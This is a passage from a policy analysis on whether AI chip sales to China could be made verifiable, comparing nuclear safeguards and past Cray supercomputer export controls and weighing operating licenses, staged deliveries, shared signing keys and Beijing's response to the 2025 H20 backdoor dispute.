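US law adds its own conditions. An American company can sell a reactor only to a country that has a nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States. The buyer must accept safeguards on what it receives, rule out military use, and get US consent before re-exporting the material or extracting plutonium from used fuel. If a state without nuclear weapons tests a nuclear device or ends its safeguards agreement, the United States can demand its goods back. Retrieving a radioactive reactor would be difficult, so the more practical penalty is to stop supplying fuel.

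China got easier terms. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty counts it among the five nuclear-weapon states, which do not have to accept inspections. Its 1985 nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States provided for exchanges of information and visits, arranged through diplomatic channels, instead of requiring IAEA safeguards. Congress demanded firmer assurances, and sales under the agreement could not begin until 1998.

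India once received nuclear technology by promising to use it peacefully, without accepting inspections. In 1974 it exploded a device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied and that used American heavy water. Congress responded with a 1978 law, and the United States began to require IAEA safeguards for all its nuclear exports. European and Russian exporters took 12 years to adopt the same policy, according to *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector* (Johnston, 1998). India refused to accept inspections in exchange for more heavy water. A German broker then smuggled in enough for three large reactors, according to the Wisconsin Project, a research group that campaigns against such exports.

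Most states without nuclear weapons have accepted the exchange. It has worked less well with states that wanted a bomb. India stayed out, and Iraq joined but ran a secret program that came to light after the 1991 Gulf War.

### A guarded Cray in New Delhi

Supercomputers resemble AI chips more closely than reactors do, because the same machine can forecast the weather or simulate a nuclear explosion. In 1984 the United States and Japan, the only countries that made them, agreed on a plan to control sales to almost everyone else. Johnston explains that the controls worked at first because the machines were large, manufacturers built only a few, and each one needed long-term support from its maker. A buyer could not easily hide one or keep it running without the maker's help.

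India wanted a supercomputer from the American company Cray to forecast the monsoon. Negotiators were deadlocked for a year before reaching a tentative deal on safeguards in December 1986, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations*. India had asked for a two-processor model but settled for a one-processor version, the XMP-14, in October 1987, according to the Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer*. In a 1987 answer to the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of India's parliament, a minister said that both models used identical processors and that the two governments would consult regularly so that later sales kept pace with the technology and with India's own abilities.

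*Fray over Cray* (Martin and Raghuram, 1996) reports that the XMP-14 went to a weather forecasting center in New Delhi and stayed under direct US security until 1994. In 1992 the Indian press complained that aeronautical engineers could not get access to it for "urgent calculations" on a combat aircraft and missiles (Auerbach, Washington Post, 1993, republished as *Delayed delivery obsoleted a Cray XMP-EA SN1205 before delivery*, 2021). Cray cited the complaint as proof that the safeguards worked. They did stop engineers who openly asked to do military work, but a user who disguised a missile calculation as weather research would have been harder to catch.

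A second Indian sale failed. Cray built a $10 million machine for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore, but US officials argued for two years over how to keep the machine from helping India's nuclear and missile programs. India pulled out in December 1992, and Cray could not find another buyer for the aging computer. Meanwhile, India had spent $10 million developing the Param, which linked up to 256 small, readily available computers. India could use the Param for nuclear work without restriction, and Auerbach reports that the latest version was 28 times as powerful as the Cray.

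Both sides of the American debate cited this case as support. Lisa Kjaer of Cray said the US government had "essentially created competition" for American companies. Gary Milhollin of the Wisconsin Project said that India's need to build its own machine vindicated the policy, and other opponents of the sale argued that the delay had slowed India's nuclear weapons work. Kjaer also said Cray would struggle to win India back because Cray's computers were better, but not by enough to overcome India's anger at giving up control over how it used them. Chinese buyers would similarly compare a monitored American chip with Huawei's.

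In the same month that India withdrew, the Bush administration was split over whether to let Cray sell a $2 million supercomputer to China's weather service. According to the Los Angeles Times' *China Computer Sale Causes Split* (1992), the machine was more than 13 times as fast as any computer the United States and its allies had sold to China. Cray promised "a highly secured system" that could be used only for weather, but the Pentagon feared China would use it for research on nuclear weapons, missiles and submarine warfare. The Clinton administration approved the sale of a Cray to China the following year.

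### The standard safeguard plan

For many later sales, the buyer signed a security safeguard plan as a condition of the export license. The standard version, in BIS's *Security Safeguard Plans (SSPs)*, contained these terms:

- The buyer would not use the computer for nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons, and would not move or upgrade it without US permission.
- The buyer's security staff would monitor it around the clock, approve its users and remove any program that broke the license conditions.
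- Software would log who used the computer, and the buyer would keep at least two years of records.
- Nobody could run programs on it remotely without US authorization.
- US officials could inspect the site on short notice and examine programs and logs.

The people who watched the machine every day therefore worked for the buyer. They had to report any breach they noticed to the exporter, and they could cut off the user responsible. Most commercial buyers only had to certify that they would follow the rules. In *Export Controls* (2000), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, told senators that officials made only limited efforts to monitor license conditions and relied largely on exporters.

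The best-known failures involved computers sold without a security plan. In 1995 the Clinton administration let exporters ship computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second) to countries such as China and Russia without a license, as long as the exporter judged the buyer to be civilian. Computer export licenses fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997, according to GAO. The change also meant that no security plan was required for a computer bound for a secret military site in Israel that US personnel could not enter, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Israel Gets U.S. Supercomputer for Secret Military Site*.

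In 1997 Russia's atomic energy minister announced that his ministry had obtained several American supercomputers for a nuclear weapons laboratory. Silicon Graphics had sold them without a license, and its chief executive said Russian officials had told the company they were for environmental science. Johnston writes that the Justice Department was investigating the company a year later. Chinese buyers used a different gap in the rules by buying machines rated at about 1,900 MTOPS, just below the 2,000 limit for military buyers, and adding circuit boards that took them well above it.

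Congress required the Commerce Department to check every computer above 2,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second) that American companies sold to any of 50 countries, including China and Russia.

### Visits in China

China had refused such visits because of concerns about sovereignty. In June 1998 it accepted an arrangement with the Commerce Department, but GAO's testimony lists five limits:

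- China did not have to grant a US request.
- A Chinese ministry would carry out any check.
- US embassy and consular staff could attend only if China invited them.
- China decided when a check took place, or whether it took place at all.
- No check could take place more than six months after the computer arrived.

Washington therefore could not rely on any notice period. In the first year under the new law, companies exported 390 computers that required a visit. The Commerce Department had checked 104 of them by September 1999, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (1999). Of the 286 it had not checked, 187 were in China. Beijing would not allow checks on computers shipped before the arrangement, and 82 later shipments did not meet the arrangement's terms.

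All 104 completed checks were favorable. In another case, still open, investigators found that a distributor had apparently sold two computers to a military user. Visits could detect diversion of that kind but revealed much less about how the computers were used. Energy Department officials told GAO that it was easy to conceal what a computer was doing. Experts could find out by examining its internal data, but that would be costly and intrusive.

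China was still limiting the number of checks each year in the early 2000s, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2004). Hong Kong did not ask for advance notice. Russia always gave access, although some government bodies wanted advance notice. India had refused some visits before it granted every request in May 2003.

The same audit found weaknesses that had little to do with foreign governments. The Commerce Department checked about 6% of the licenses it approved for countries of concern in fiscal years 2000 to 2002. Its agents gave 62 favorable ratings without seeing the goods. A company that failed a check went on a confidential watch list but could still get licenses. Officials said that no closed enforcement case had begun with a check.

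The US and Chinese governments reached a new agreement in 2004, but its terms are classified, according to eWeek's *GAO Seeks Suspension of High-Tech Export Program*. GAO was still warning in 2008 that the Commerce Department had no agreement with China on site reviews under a program that let trusted companies import without individual licenses. The department replied that it could use the 2004 agreement.

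A tougher penalty may have improved inspectors' access. In October 2022 BIS announced that it would begin restricting exports to a company if a foreign government blocked a check on it for 60 days, and could impose stricter limits after another 60 days. BIS approved 62 checks in China and Hong Kong in fiscal year 2022 and 238 the next year, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026). The end of China's pandemic restrictions and BIS's own priorities could also explain some of the increase.

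The inspector general mostly blames BIS for the problems with the visits. BIS approved 642 checks in China and Hong Kong over five years, or about one for every 14,600 exports. Staff left 99 open for months or years and never carried out 23. In 13 cases with unsatisfactory results, BIS did not put the Chinese parties on its watch list on time. The audit doesn't count Chinese refusals or delays, but it shows that a verification deal could fail through U.S. neglect even if China cooperated.

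### Chips compared with reactors and supercomputers

| Good | Check | Penalty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian nuclear technology | IAEA inspections and material accounts | Loss of supply; sometimes a US right to take goods back | Most states accepted; India refused and Iraq cheated |
| One Cray for India's weather service | Direct US security | Loss of access for military users | Military engineers could not use it |
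| Other supercomputers | The buyer's staff and logs, with US inspection rights | Loss of access; possible loss of future licenses | The US government left most monitoring to exporters |
| American computers and other sensitive goods in China | Visits that need Beijing's cooperation | A watch list; export restrictions since 2022 | Few visits, which reveal location better than use |

The New Delhi Cray is the best precedent for close monitoring, but one computer with a known group of users is much easier to guard than a cloud service. The Chinese cloud company's 100,000 H200s would at least be in a single data center. But the standard safeguard plan banned remote use unless Washington approved it, and cloud companies sell remote use. The company's security staff could not realistically inspect every program that thousands of customers run.

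Nuclear inspectors can also look for missing material, since a later measurement may reveal that an operator has diverted plutonium. A chip can switch within seconds from running a shopping assistant to simulating a weapon, then switch back before an inspector arrives. Nothing will be missing, so evidence of use has to come from records made while the chip is working. In the supercomputer sales, the buyer kept those records, which is a good argument for having the chip produce them instead.

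O'Keefe warns against copying nuclear controls too closely. He notes that AI chips have far more harmless uses than highly enriched uranium, and that nuclear inspection methods took decades to develop.

AI chips may not allow that much time, because computers become outdated much faster than reactors. In 1993 the United States defined a supercomputer as a machine above 2,000 MTOPS. BIS expected companies to be selling single chips that fast by late 1999 or early 2000. In December 2003 it raised the threshold for special permission to 190,000 MTOPS for most computers, according to its *High Performance Computer Update* (2003). A two-year argument over safeguards, like the one over the second Indian Cray, would use up much of an AI chip's commercial life.

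The chips' rapid aging also gives the seller some leverage, because within a few years the cloud company would want something better than its H200s. The 1987 deal with India allowed for this with regular talks about more powerful machines. Washington could similarly release each new generation of chips only after the buyer had passed the checks on the previous one. That would work only while Chinese chips remained well behind, and India took just three years to build the Param.

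## Could China rely on the offer, and could the United States take it back?

An American promise to keep selling verified chips would be weak, because BIS can revoke an export license at any time and Congress can change the law that gives BIS its powers. The United States cannot take back an ordinary H200 once a Chinese buyer has it, but it could turn off a chip that needed an expiring license to operate by not renewing that license.

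### The commitment problem

Two governments can fail to reach a deal that both prefer to no deal, because each expects the other to have a reason to break it later and no higher authority can enforce it. This is called a commitment problem. The political scientist James Fearon made it one of his main explanations for war in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). He thought bargaining was especially hard over things that strengthen their owner in later bargaining, such as strategic territory.

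Delivering the chips may change each side's bargaining power. Once the Chinese cloud company had all 100,000 H200s, it would have less to lose by turning inspectors away. But once the company had built its business on them, Washington could demand more intrusive checks in return for replacements. Each side also gives up something it cannot recover. The United States hands over the chips, while the Chinese side reveals information about its data center and may lose time if it puts off work on its own chips.

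In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling suggested dividing an agreement into small steps. Neither side then gains much by cheating at any one step, and whichever side cheats loses all the remaining steps.

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran shows how hard it is to rely on sanctions relief. During the negotiations, 47 Republican senators led by Tom Cotton warned Iran's leaders that the next president could revoke the agreement "with the stroke of a pen". Under the deal, Iran shipped most of its enriched uranium abroad and filled a reactor's core with concrete, and the United States lifted many of its sanctions. President Trump withdrew in 2018, although international inspectors had reported that Iran was complying, and Iran later enriched uranium far beyond the deal's limits. When the Biden administration tried to revive the deal, Iran asked for a guarantee that no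 later president would withdraw, and American officials said they could not give one.

Daniel Drezner, another political scientist, argued in *The Sanctions Paradox* (1999) that countries concede less to an adversary they expect to face again, because a concession now weakens them in the next dispute. He was writing about threats of sanctions, but a similar worry applies to offers.

An ordinary chip sale avoids part of this problem. A delivered H200 is more like a cash payment than sanctions relief because nobody can withdraw it, so the buyer has to trust the seller only about future deliveries. Requiring a license to operate the chip would remove that advantage, since the seller could withhold the license after delivery.

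### Stopping shipments and stopping chips

Section 750.8 of BIS's regulations lets it revoke export licenses. Until 2011, that section provided for revocation when BIS knew that someone had broken the export rules or was about to. BIS then deleted those words to make clear that it could also revoke a license for other reasons, including foreign policy, according to the Federal Register's *Amendment to the Export Administration Regulations* (2011). A Chinese buyer could therefore follow every condition and still lose its license.

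Other kinds of permission would be no safer. BIS can grant a license for longer than the usual four years, such as for a multi-year project, but it can revoke that license as easily as a shorter one. It can also revoke license exceptions, which let companies export without applying for a license (eCFR, *Protective administrative measures*).

The seller could lose reporting on the chips if the United States loosened its export controls. Under BIS's rules, many license conditions lapse if the goods can later be exported without a license. If BIS relaxed its controls on the H200, as it has on older computers, a duty to report on the 100,000 chips could end while they were still running, unless the buyer had also accepted that duty in a separate agreement.

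Suppose again that Washington ends the deal after 40,000 of the 100,000 chips have arrived.

| Type of sale | Undelivered 60,000 chips | Delivered 40,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chips | Never arrive | Keep running |
| Chips with 90-day operating licenses | Never arrive | Stop within 90 days of their last renewal |

If the United States waits until all 100,000 ordinary chips have arrived, revoking the export license will achieve almost nothing. The United States can still refuse to sell the next generation and block replacements for chips that fail. But if 5% of the chips failed each year, about 77,000 would still work after five years, so blocking replacements would be only a mild punishment for the cloud company.

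Operating licenses would give the seller an effective remedy. If the company trained a military model or expelled the inspectors, the issuer could stop renewing the licenses, and the data center would shut down within three months. But the issuer could do the same to a company that had followed every rule, in order to win a dispute over Taiwan or tariffs. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) lists demands that Washington might attach to chip exports in general, including trade concessions, higher military spending and looser regulation of American technology companies. A buyer would have reason to expect similar demands at renewal.

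Both uses of the switch involve the same signature, so they are hard to separate. Aarne and Petrie, who favor this kind of technology, warn that one bloc could also exploit deliberate flaws in an operating-license mechanism to restrict another bloc's chips in unexpected ways. An operating license therefore makes the sale safer for the United States but less attractive to China. The United States would probably have to offer a better chip or a lower price to compensate.

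### What a risk of cutoff costs the buyer

Suppose that the chance of a cutoff is the same every year and that any cutoff comes at the end of a year. On average, the buyer gets:

years of access = 1 ÷ yearly chance of cutoff

The average time until a cutoff is two years if the chance of one is 50% each year, and ten years if it is 10%. Even at 10%, there is a 41% chance of a cutoff within the first five years.

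AI chips become outdated in much less than ten years. If an H200 is useful for five years, a buyer would get an average of 1.9 useful years from a chip with a 50% yearly risk of being turned off, and 4.1 years from one with a 10% risk. If an ordinary H200 is worth $30,000, one that needs an operating license would be worth about $11,600 at the higher risk and $24,600 at the lower. This calculation treats all five years as equally valuable, although the early years are probably worth more.

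The same risk affects whether China should delay its own chip industry. Imagine that delay would save China $10 billion a year for as long as imports continued, but that a cutoff would then cost it $40 billion, because it would be short of chips while it caught up. These numbers are invented. Delay pays if:

yearly saving ÷ yearly chance of cutoff > cost of a cutoff

At a 50% risk, China would save an average of $20 billion before losing $40 billion, so it should keep building. At 10%, it would save an average of $100 billion, so it would gain by delaying. The break-even risk is 25%.

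If a cutoff also turned off the chips already delivered, its cost would double to $80 billion and the break-even risk would fall to 12.5%. At a risk of 20%, China would delay its own chips if the imports were ordinary H200s, but not if Washington could turn them off. An off switch would therefore undermine the administration's hope of keeping Chinese developers dependent on American technology.

China can buy American chips while building its own, and it seems to be doing so. Wei Shaojun, vice chairman of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, said in January 2026 that even with Nvidia imports "our determination to pursue independent innovation will remain unwavering". Khawam (2026), in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*, quotes him as adding that the purpose of importing was to catch up better. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to slow Huawei down by selling chips to China, but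 less of one for a verification deal, which doesn't need China to abandon its own chips. China only has to find the American chips useful enough to accept the checks for as long as the supply lasts.

### American credibility after 2025 and 2026

The 50% figure is close to China's recent experience. In 2022, 2023 and 2025, Washington cut off the best AI chips that Nvidia was then selling in China, which makes three of the five years from 2022 to 2026. Five years is a short record, and Washington had not promised to keep any of those chips available. It might be more reluctant to break a formal agreement, especially one that gave it information it wanted. Still, a Chinese official who estimated the yearly risk at 10% would need a reason to expect cutoffs to become so much rarer.

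Because of the reversals in China's favor, Beijing may now doubt American threats to withhold chips as much as it doubts American promises to supply them. Under the Biden administration, Chinese officials lobbied hard for better chips. But after Washington restored H20 sales in 2025, Beijing told companies not to buy the chip. Khawam suggests that Beijing was probably trying to protect its own industry and press for more advanced chips. Whatever its reasons, within months Washington was offering the H200, a better chip.

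Other countries had a similar experience with a more formal offer. The AI Diffusion Framework would have capped most countries at 50,000 H100-equivalents through 2027 and doubled the cap for any country that signed an agreement with the United States. President Trump scrapped the framework before it took effect, so a government that had begun negotiating for the higher cap would have wasted its time.

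Nvidia can also stop the supply, as it did in November 2026. It did not say whether the halt was temporary or permanent, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). The company was setting up a board committee on national security and export controls at the time, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. An agreement between governments would therefore also need a supply contract with Nvidia. Without one, the cloud company could hold a valid export license and receive no chips.

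### Can a president bind Congress or a successor?

A president cannot bind Congress or a future president to the offer. The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign commerce, and presidents control exports only because Congress has delegated that power to them. A new president can replace a predecessor's regulations and refuse to renew the export licenses that predecessor granted.

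Congress could cancel export licenses that have already been granted. The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), introduced in April, would do this for every license to export covered AI chips to China, including the H200. Until two weeks after the administration had sent Congress a strategy for winning the AI race, BIS would have to reject new applications within one business day. The bill's ban on stronger chips has no exception for chips that carry verification. Cotton, who organized the 2015 letter to Iran, is one of its sponsors. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Mast offered in June, has the same cancellation clause.

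The cancellation clause may not survive in the final defense bill, but Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reports that the three chip measures had changed little. According to a Brookings Institution scholar quoted in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Trump would find it hard to veto the measures because he wants the military spending in the same bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, said the chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass was as high as 65%.

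Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 elections and were due to take control in January, with majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. Members of both parties supported tighter chip controls, so China had little reason to expect the new Congress to be friendlier.

A law could block an offer, but it could also make one more durable. The Business Times opinion article *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* argues that the pending bills would produce rules that a future president "could not trade away over dinner". If Congress instead passed a law authorizing sales of verified chips for five years, a future president could not easily cancel those sales either. A later Congress could repeal the law, but only with a majority in both chambers and either the president's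 signature or enough votes to override a veto.

Congress could also review each sale in advance, as it does for major arms exports. Presidents must notify Congress of those sales, and Congress can pass a resolution to block them. Members have introduced about 300 such resolutions since the 1970s, and none has stopped a sale, according to Khawam. Much of Congress's influence comes from informal talks before the official notice, when a senior committee member can ask for a delay. Khawam sees a strong argument for reviewing sales of the most advanced chips this way instead of banning them, because a ban can outlast the reasons for it.

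That approach would suit the bargain because it would leave room for a Blackwell sale with verification. Lawmakers who had examined the terms and let the sale proceed would also find it more awkward to cancel a year later. But the approach depends on some trust between the president and Congress, and the pending bills exist largely because that trust is missing.

### Smaller steps and published grounds

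Staged deliveries would reduce the need for trust without requiring new technology. Nvidia could ship the 100,000 chips in ten batches of 10,000, and the cloud company could pay for each batch on arrival. BIS would allow the next batch only after the previous ones had passed their checks. If the company cheated after the first batch, it would keep 10,000 chips and lose access to the other 90,000.

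This protection weakens with every delivery. After the ninth batch, the company has 90,000 chips and only 10,000 still to come. The prospect of a newer generation of chips can restore some of the seller's leverage, if the buyer finds it credible. Staging also leaves the buyer with some risk, because a data center built for 100,000 chips is a poor investment if deliveries stop at 40,000.

BIS could also publish its grounds for revoking a license or refusing to renew one. The list might include a failed location check, a missing chip or a refused inspection, and exclude trade disputes. It would help other governments judge who had broken the deal, so an arbitrary cutoff would do the United States more diplomatic harm. But BIS deleted the old grounds from Section 750.8 without public comment, and it could delete new ones the same way. The list would be more convincing if Congress wrote it into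 law, particularly if the law also required BIS to notify the buyer and wait 60 days before acting.

### Giving a third party the keys

Another remedy is to end Washington's sole control over renewal. The United States, China and a neutral body could each hold a signing key, and the chips would keep running as long as any two of the three signed. Washington could not turn off the data center by itself, but it and the neutral body could do so together by refusing to sign after a Chinese violation.

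The outcome of any dispute would then depend on the neutral body, which both governments would pressure. The United States would have the advantage if that body relied on American banks or technology. The number of required signatures also matters. Aarne and Petrie describe a chip with two security processors, one made by each bloc, that locks if the processors disagree. Neither bloc could then secretly approve a forbidden use, but either could stop the chip by making its own processor disagree. That design would suit a treaty in which both sides mainly fear cheating, but it would not reassure a buyer who mainly fears a cutoff.

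A third party could also hold spare chips. If 5% of the chips failed each year, the cloud company would need about 25,000 spares to keep 100,000 running for five years. The spares would have to be stored inside China, because BIS could block shipments from a warehouse in Singapore. The seller would then have $750 million in extra chips in China. Inspectors would have to count them, since chips in storage cannot respond to location checks.

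### Replacing discretion with rules

A chip could also follow fixed rules instead of requiring someone's approval. With FlexHEG's guarantee processor, the parties could decide in advance who may change those rules, from the chip's owner alone to a group of states. Petrie and colleagues keep the mechanism that responds to tampering separate from this processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

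But the processor needs security updates. Petrie and colleagues suggest that it might have to install one about every three months, or block the chip from working. Whoever signs the updates could then shut down the chip by withholding them. The design would bring back the discretion it was supposed to remove, unless the parties also agreed on what happens when an update is late.

One answer is to let the chips keep working in a limited way instead of shutting down. Aarne and Petrie propose a baseline set of rules as a kind of bill of rights for chip owners, and Petrie and colleagues discuss workloads that nobody could later forbid. If the cloud company's operating licenses expired, it might still be allowed to link up to 256 chips, enough to keep serving customers but not to train a very large model.

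Suppose, in the earlier example, turning off the delivered chips accounts for $40 billion of China's $80 billion loss, and the fallback saves half of that. A cutoff would then cost $60 billion, and the break-even risk would rise from 12.5% to about 17%. The seller would give up the power to stop smaller military projects but keep much of its protection against a large forbidden training run. This looks like a better compromise than a full off switch, but it would depend on a processor that nobody has yet built into a commercial AI chip.

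### Making both sides pay for a breach

Each side could deposit money that it would lose by breaking the agreement. If Washington turned off the 100,000 chips after one year of a five-year life, the cloud company would lose about four-fifths of their value, or $2.4 billion. A deposit of that size would cover the hardware but not the lost business.

Congress is unlikely to set aside $2.4 billion for a Chinese company. A more realistic source is the $750 million tariff on the order. An independent account could hold it for five years, then pay it to the Treasury if the United States kept the deal or return it to the buyer if Washington ended the deal without cause. That would cover less than a third of the loss, but it would also give the government a financial reason to keep the deal. The buyer could deposit a similar amount and forfeit it after a proven violation.

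Federal courts have some precedent for making the government pay when it breaks a contract. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), Congress had changed accounting rules that regulators had promised to several savings banks. Congress was free to change the law, but the Supreme Court held the government liable for breaking its contracts with the banks. A carefully written chip agreement might create a similar liability, although courts could be more reluctant to award damages in a case about national security.

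China can already retaliate informally if the United States cuts off chip sales. It dominates the processing of rare earths, which American manufacturers need for magnets, and in July 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked renewed sales of Nvidia's H20 chip in China to a deal over those magnets. The threat of retaliation probably makes a sudden American cutoff less likely, but actual retaliation could turn a dispute over one data center into a wider trade fight.

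Deposits would require someone to decide whether a cutoff was justified, and on-chip verification could help the buyer defend itself. Signed reports showing that all 100,000 chips had stayed in place and run approved firmware would be good evidence against a false accusation of smuggling. They would be much less useful if American officials accused the company of working for the Chinese military. The best evidence for that charge might come from spies or intercepted messages, which the officials would be reluctant to show a neutral judge.

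## Why would China accept or refuse?

Chinese AI companies would probably accept location checks to get Blackwell chips. Beijing, which decides whether the chips may enter the country, would be harder to persuade. It has rationed imports even of chips with no known monitoring, and in 2025 it cited an American proposal to track chips as a reason for questioning Nvidia.

### The companies, the chipmakers and the state

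The AI companies want American chips mainly for training. Chinese alternatives have yet to match the H200, especially when it runs Nvidia's software, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. The companies' reported orders for more than 2 million H200s may exceed their needs, since buyers who expect rationing have a reason to order too many. But prices suggest a shortage. In October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, roughly three times the price a year earlier. A server with smuggled Blackwell chips cost more than 20 million yuan. Both prices come from one person familiar with the market.

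ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent also ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker Nvidia product that US rules allow. The order had a list price of over $35 billion, or roughly $12,000 per card.

Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers would like those orders, even if they can already sell everything they make. A monitored Nvidia chip would threaten them less than an unmonitored one of the same quality. Dataquest's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, an opinion piece against the American tracking bill, predicts that Chinese companies would advertise their own products as tracking-free. The prediction is about sales to America's allies, but Huawei could make the same pitch to buyers in China.

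The Chinese government wants both strong AI companies and an industry that the United States cannot cut off. Tang and Tran cite reports that Chinese firms had been warned not to buy foreign chips unless strictly necessary. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* argues that Washington's hope of keeping China dependent on American AI technology conflicts with Beijing's drive for self-reliance, which the US export controls of October 2022 greatly accelerated.

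A verified chip would have to satisfy at least two Chinese agencies, which could object for different reasons. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, approves each H200 purchase. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, handles data security.

### The H20 backdoor dispute

American lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks, in May 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). In July, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan also recommended exploring them. That month, China's Ministry of State Security warned that some foreign chips might contain deliberate backdoors, which would give outsiders hidden access.

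The CAC summoned Nvidia on 31 July, about two weeks after Washington agreed to allow H20 sales again. It asked the company to explain "backdoor safety risks" in the H20 and submit supporting material, according to Fortune (2025).

Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) translates the regulator's statement. The regulator said that Nvidia's chips had serious security problems, that American lawmakers wanted tracking features in exported chips, and that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technologies were already mature. The statement did not name any of the experts or describe a specific flaw in the H20.

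Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, claimed that hardware backdoors could allow "remote shutdown", according to The Sun Malaysia. The state newspaper People's Daily demanded "convincing security proofs" from Nvidia.

On the day of the summons, Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. Its longer reply, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, also argued against adding them. It cited the Clipper Chip, a 1993 American encryption chip that gave the government a way to read users' messages. Researchers found flaws in the chip, and the built-in access undermined public confidence. Nvidia did defend optional software that monitors chips with the user's knowledge and consent.

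None of this establishes whether the H20 had a backdoor. The regulator's public evidence showed at most that someone could build tracking into a chip. Nvidia had a strong reason to tell the truth, since it could lose customers everywhere if someone found a backdoor, but also a strong reason to deny having one. A buyer could not easily check. Asia Times quotes a Chinese commentator who cites the chairman of the security company Qihoo 360 as claiming that someone could plant malicious code during manufacturing, packaging or testing, and that Chinese users would struggle to find it.

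The dispute also shows how the American debate can affect a later offer. When Representative Foster backed the bill in May 2025, he said, "I know we have the technical tools" to keep AI out of the wrong hands. Such claims help persuade Congress that location checks are feasible, but also make it easier for Chinese officials to suspect that Nvidia's chips already include them.

A formal cybersecurity review was a greater threat than the possible fines, which were at most 500,000 yuan for a company. In 2023 the CAC reviewed the American memory maker Micron and failed it after 51 days. Some operators of critical infrastructure then had to remove Micron's products, and other Chinese companies became cautious about buying them. According to Geopolitechs, a similar review of Nvidia would become more likely if Washington kept pushing location checks. Beijing therefore already has a legal procedure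 for refusing a verified chip, even if a Chinese company has agreed to buy it.

### What do Chinese critics object to?

Chinese critics often treat tracking and remote shutdown as one threat, although a chip can have either without the other. The text of the Chip Security Act does not require features that hinder a chip's operation, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", according to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*. Geofencing makes a device stop working outside an approved area. An offer could rule out both kill switches and geofencing, but Beijing might still worry that accepting location checks would lead to pressure to accept more. Dataquest reports that a later version of the bill raised the possibility of "workload verification methods".

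Durdu (2025), a doctoral student at China Foreign Affairs University, argues in *Why the U.S. Chip Security Act raises alarms* that on-chip tracking could become a target for hackers and a tool for espionage. Durdu accepts that the United States has legitimate security concerns, and suggests that trackers placed in shipments could address them less intrusively. Such trackers might catch a smuggler in Malaysia, but they would show nothing about a chip after someone unpacked it. The state broadcaster CGTN published the article on its website with a note that the article reflects only the author's views.

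Some other commentators welcomed the dispute as a chance for Chinese chipmakers. Wang Xinxi, a technology columnist quoted by Asia Times, claimed that Huawei's Ascend 910B already had more computing power than the H20, and that Chinese companies chose the H20 only for its memory bandwidth and software. That argument would be much weaker if the chip on offer were a Blackwell.

China could also object to being the only country under inspection. The United States banned Huawei routers in 2019 over concerns about backdoors, so Chinese officials could reasonably ask why they should accept American-controlled monitoring in their own data centers. Pan Helin, a member of an expert committee at China's industry ministry, defended China's summons of Nvidia as in line with international practice, according to CTILS's *Experts* (2025).

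### Beijing's import decisions

After the summons, Beijing discouraged purchases of the H20 without announcing a ban. Over several weeks, authorities sent notices to a range of companies, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). The notices most strongly discouraged using the chips for government or national security work, whether by state-owned or private companies.

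That emphasis suggests that officials took the security risk seriously. Officials who only wanted to help Huawei would have had less reason to single out sensitive work, though government contracts are also an easy place to favor domestic suppliers. The refusal is weak evidence about how China would respond to verification, because the H20 was a poor reward. Senior American officials had publicly said that it was not an advanced chip and that selling it could slow Huawei's growth, which made Chinese observers more skeptical. China's commerce ministry also denied having asked for the H20 to become available again, which would make it awkward for China to accept inspections in exchange for the chip.

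Beijing was more interested in the H200, but it approved the purchase of far more chips than were delivered. In January 2026, customs authorities told shipping agents that the chip could not enter China. Later that month, Beijing gave ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent approval to buy more than 400,000, according to The Business Times' *China approves first batch of Nvidia H200 chip imports*. That was about a fifth of the number Chinese companies had reportedly ordered.

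Few of those approvals became purchases at first. The Decoder's *China greenlights 400,000 Nvidia H200 chip imports for tech giants* cites a source who told Reuters that Beijing's conditions were too restrictive and customers were not yet ordering. By March, Nvidia was restarting H200 production after new reports of Chinese approval, and Jensen Huang said "many customers in China" had placed orders, according to PC Gamer's *China reportedly approves imports of Nvidia's H200 GPU*. Deliveries were still negligible in July. If China announced that it accepted verified chips, the announcement would likewise mean little until the chips were running.

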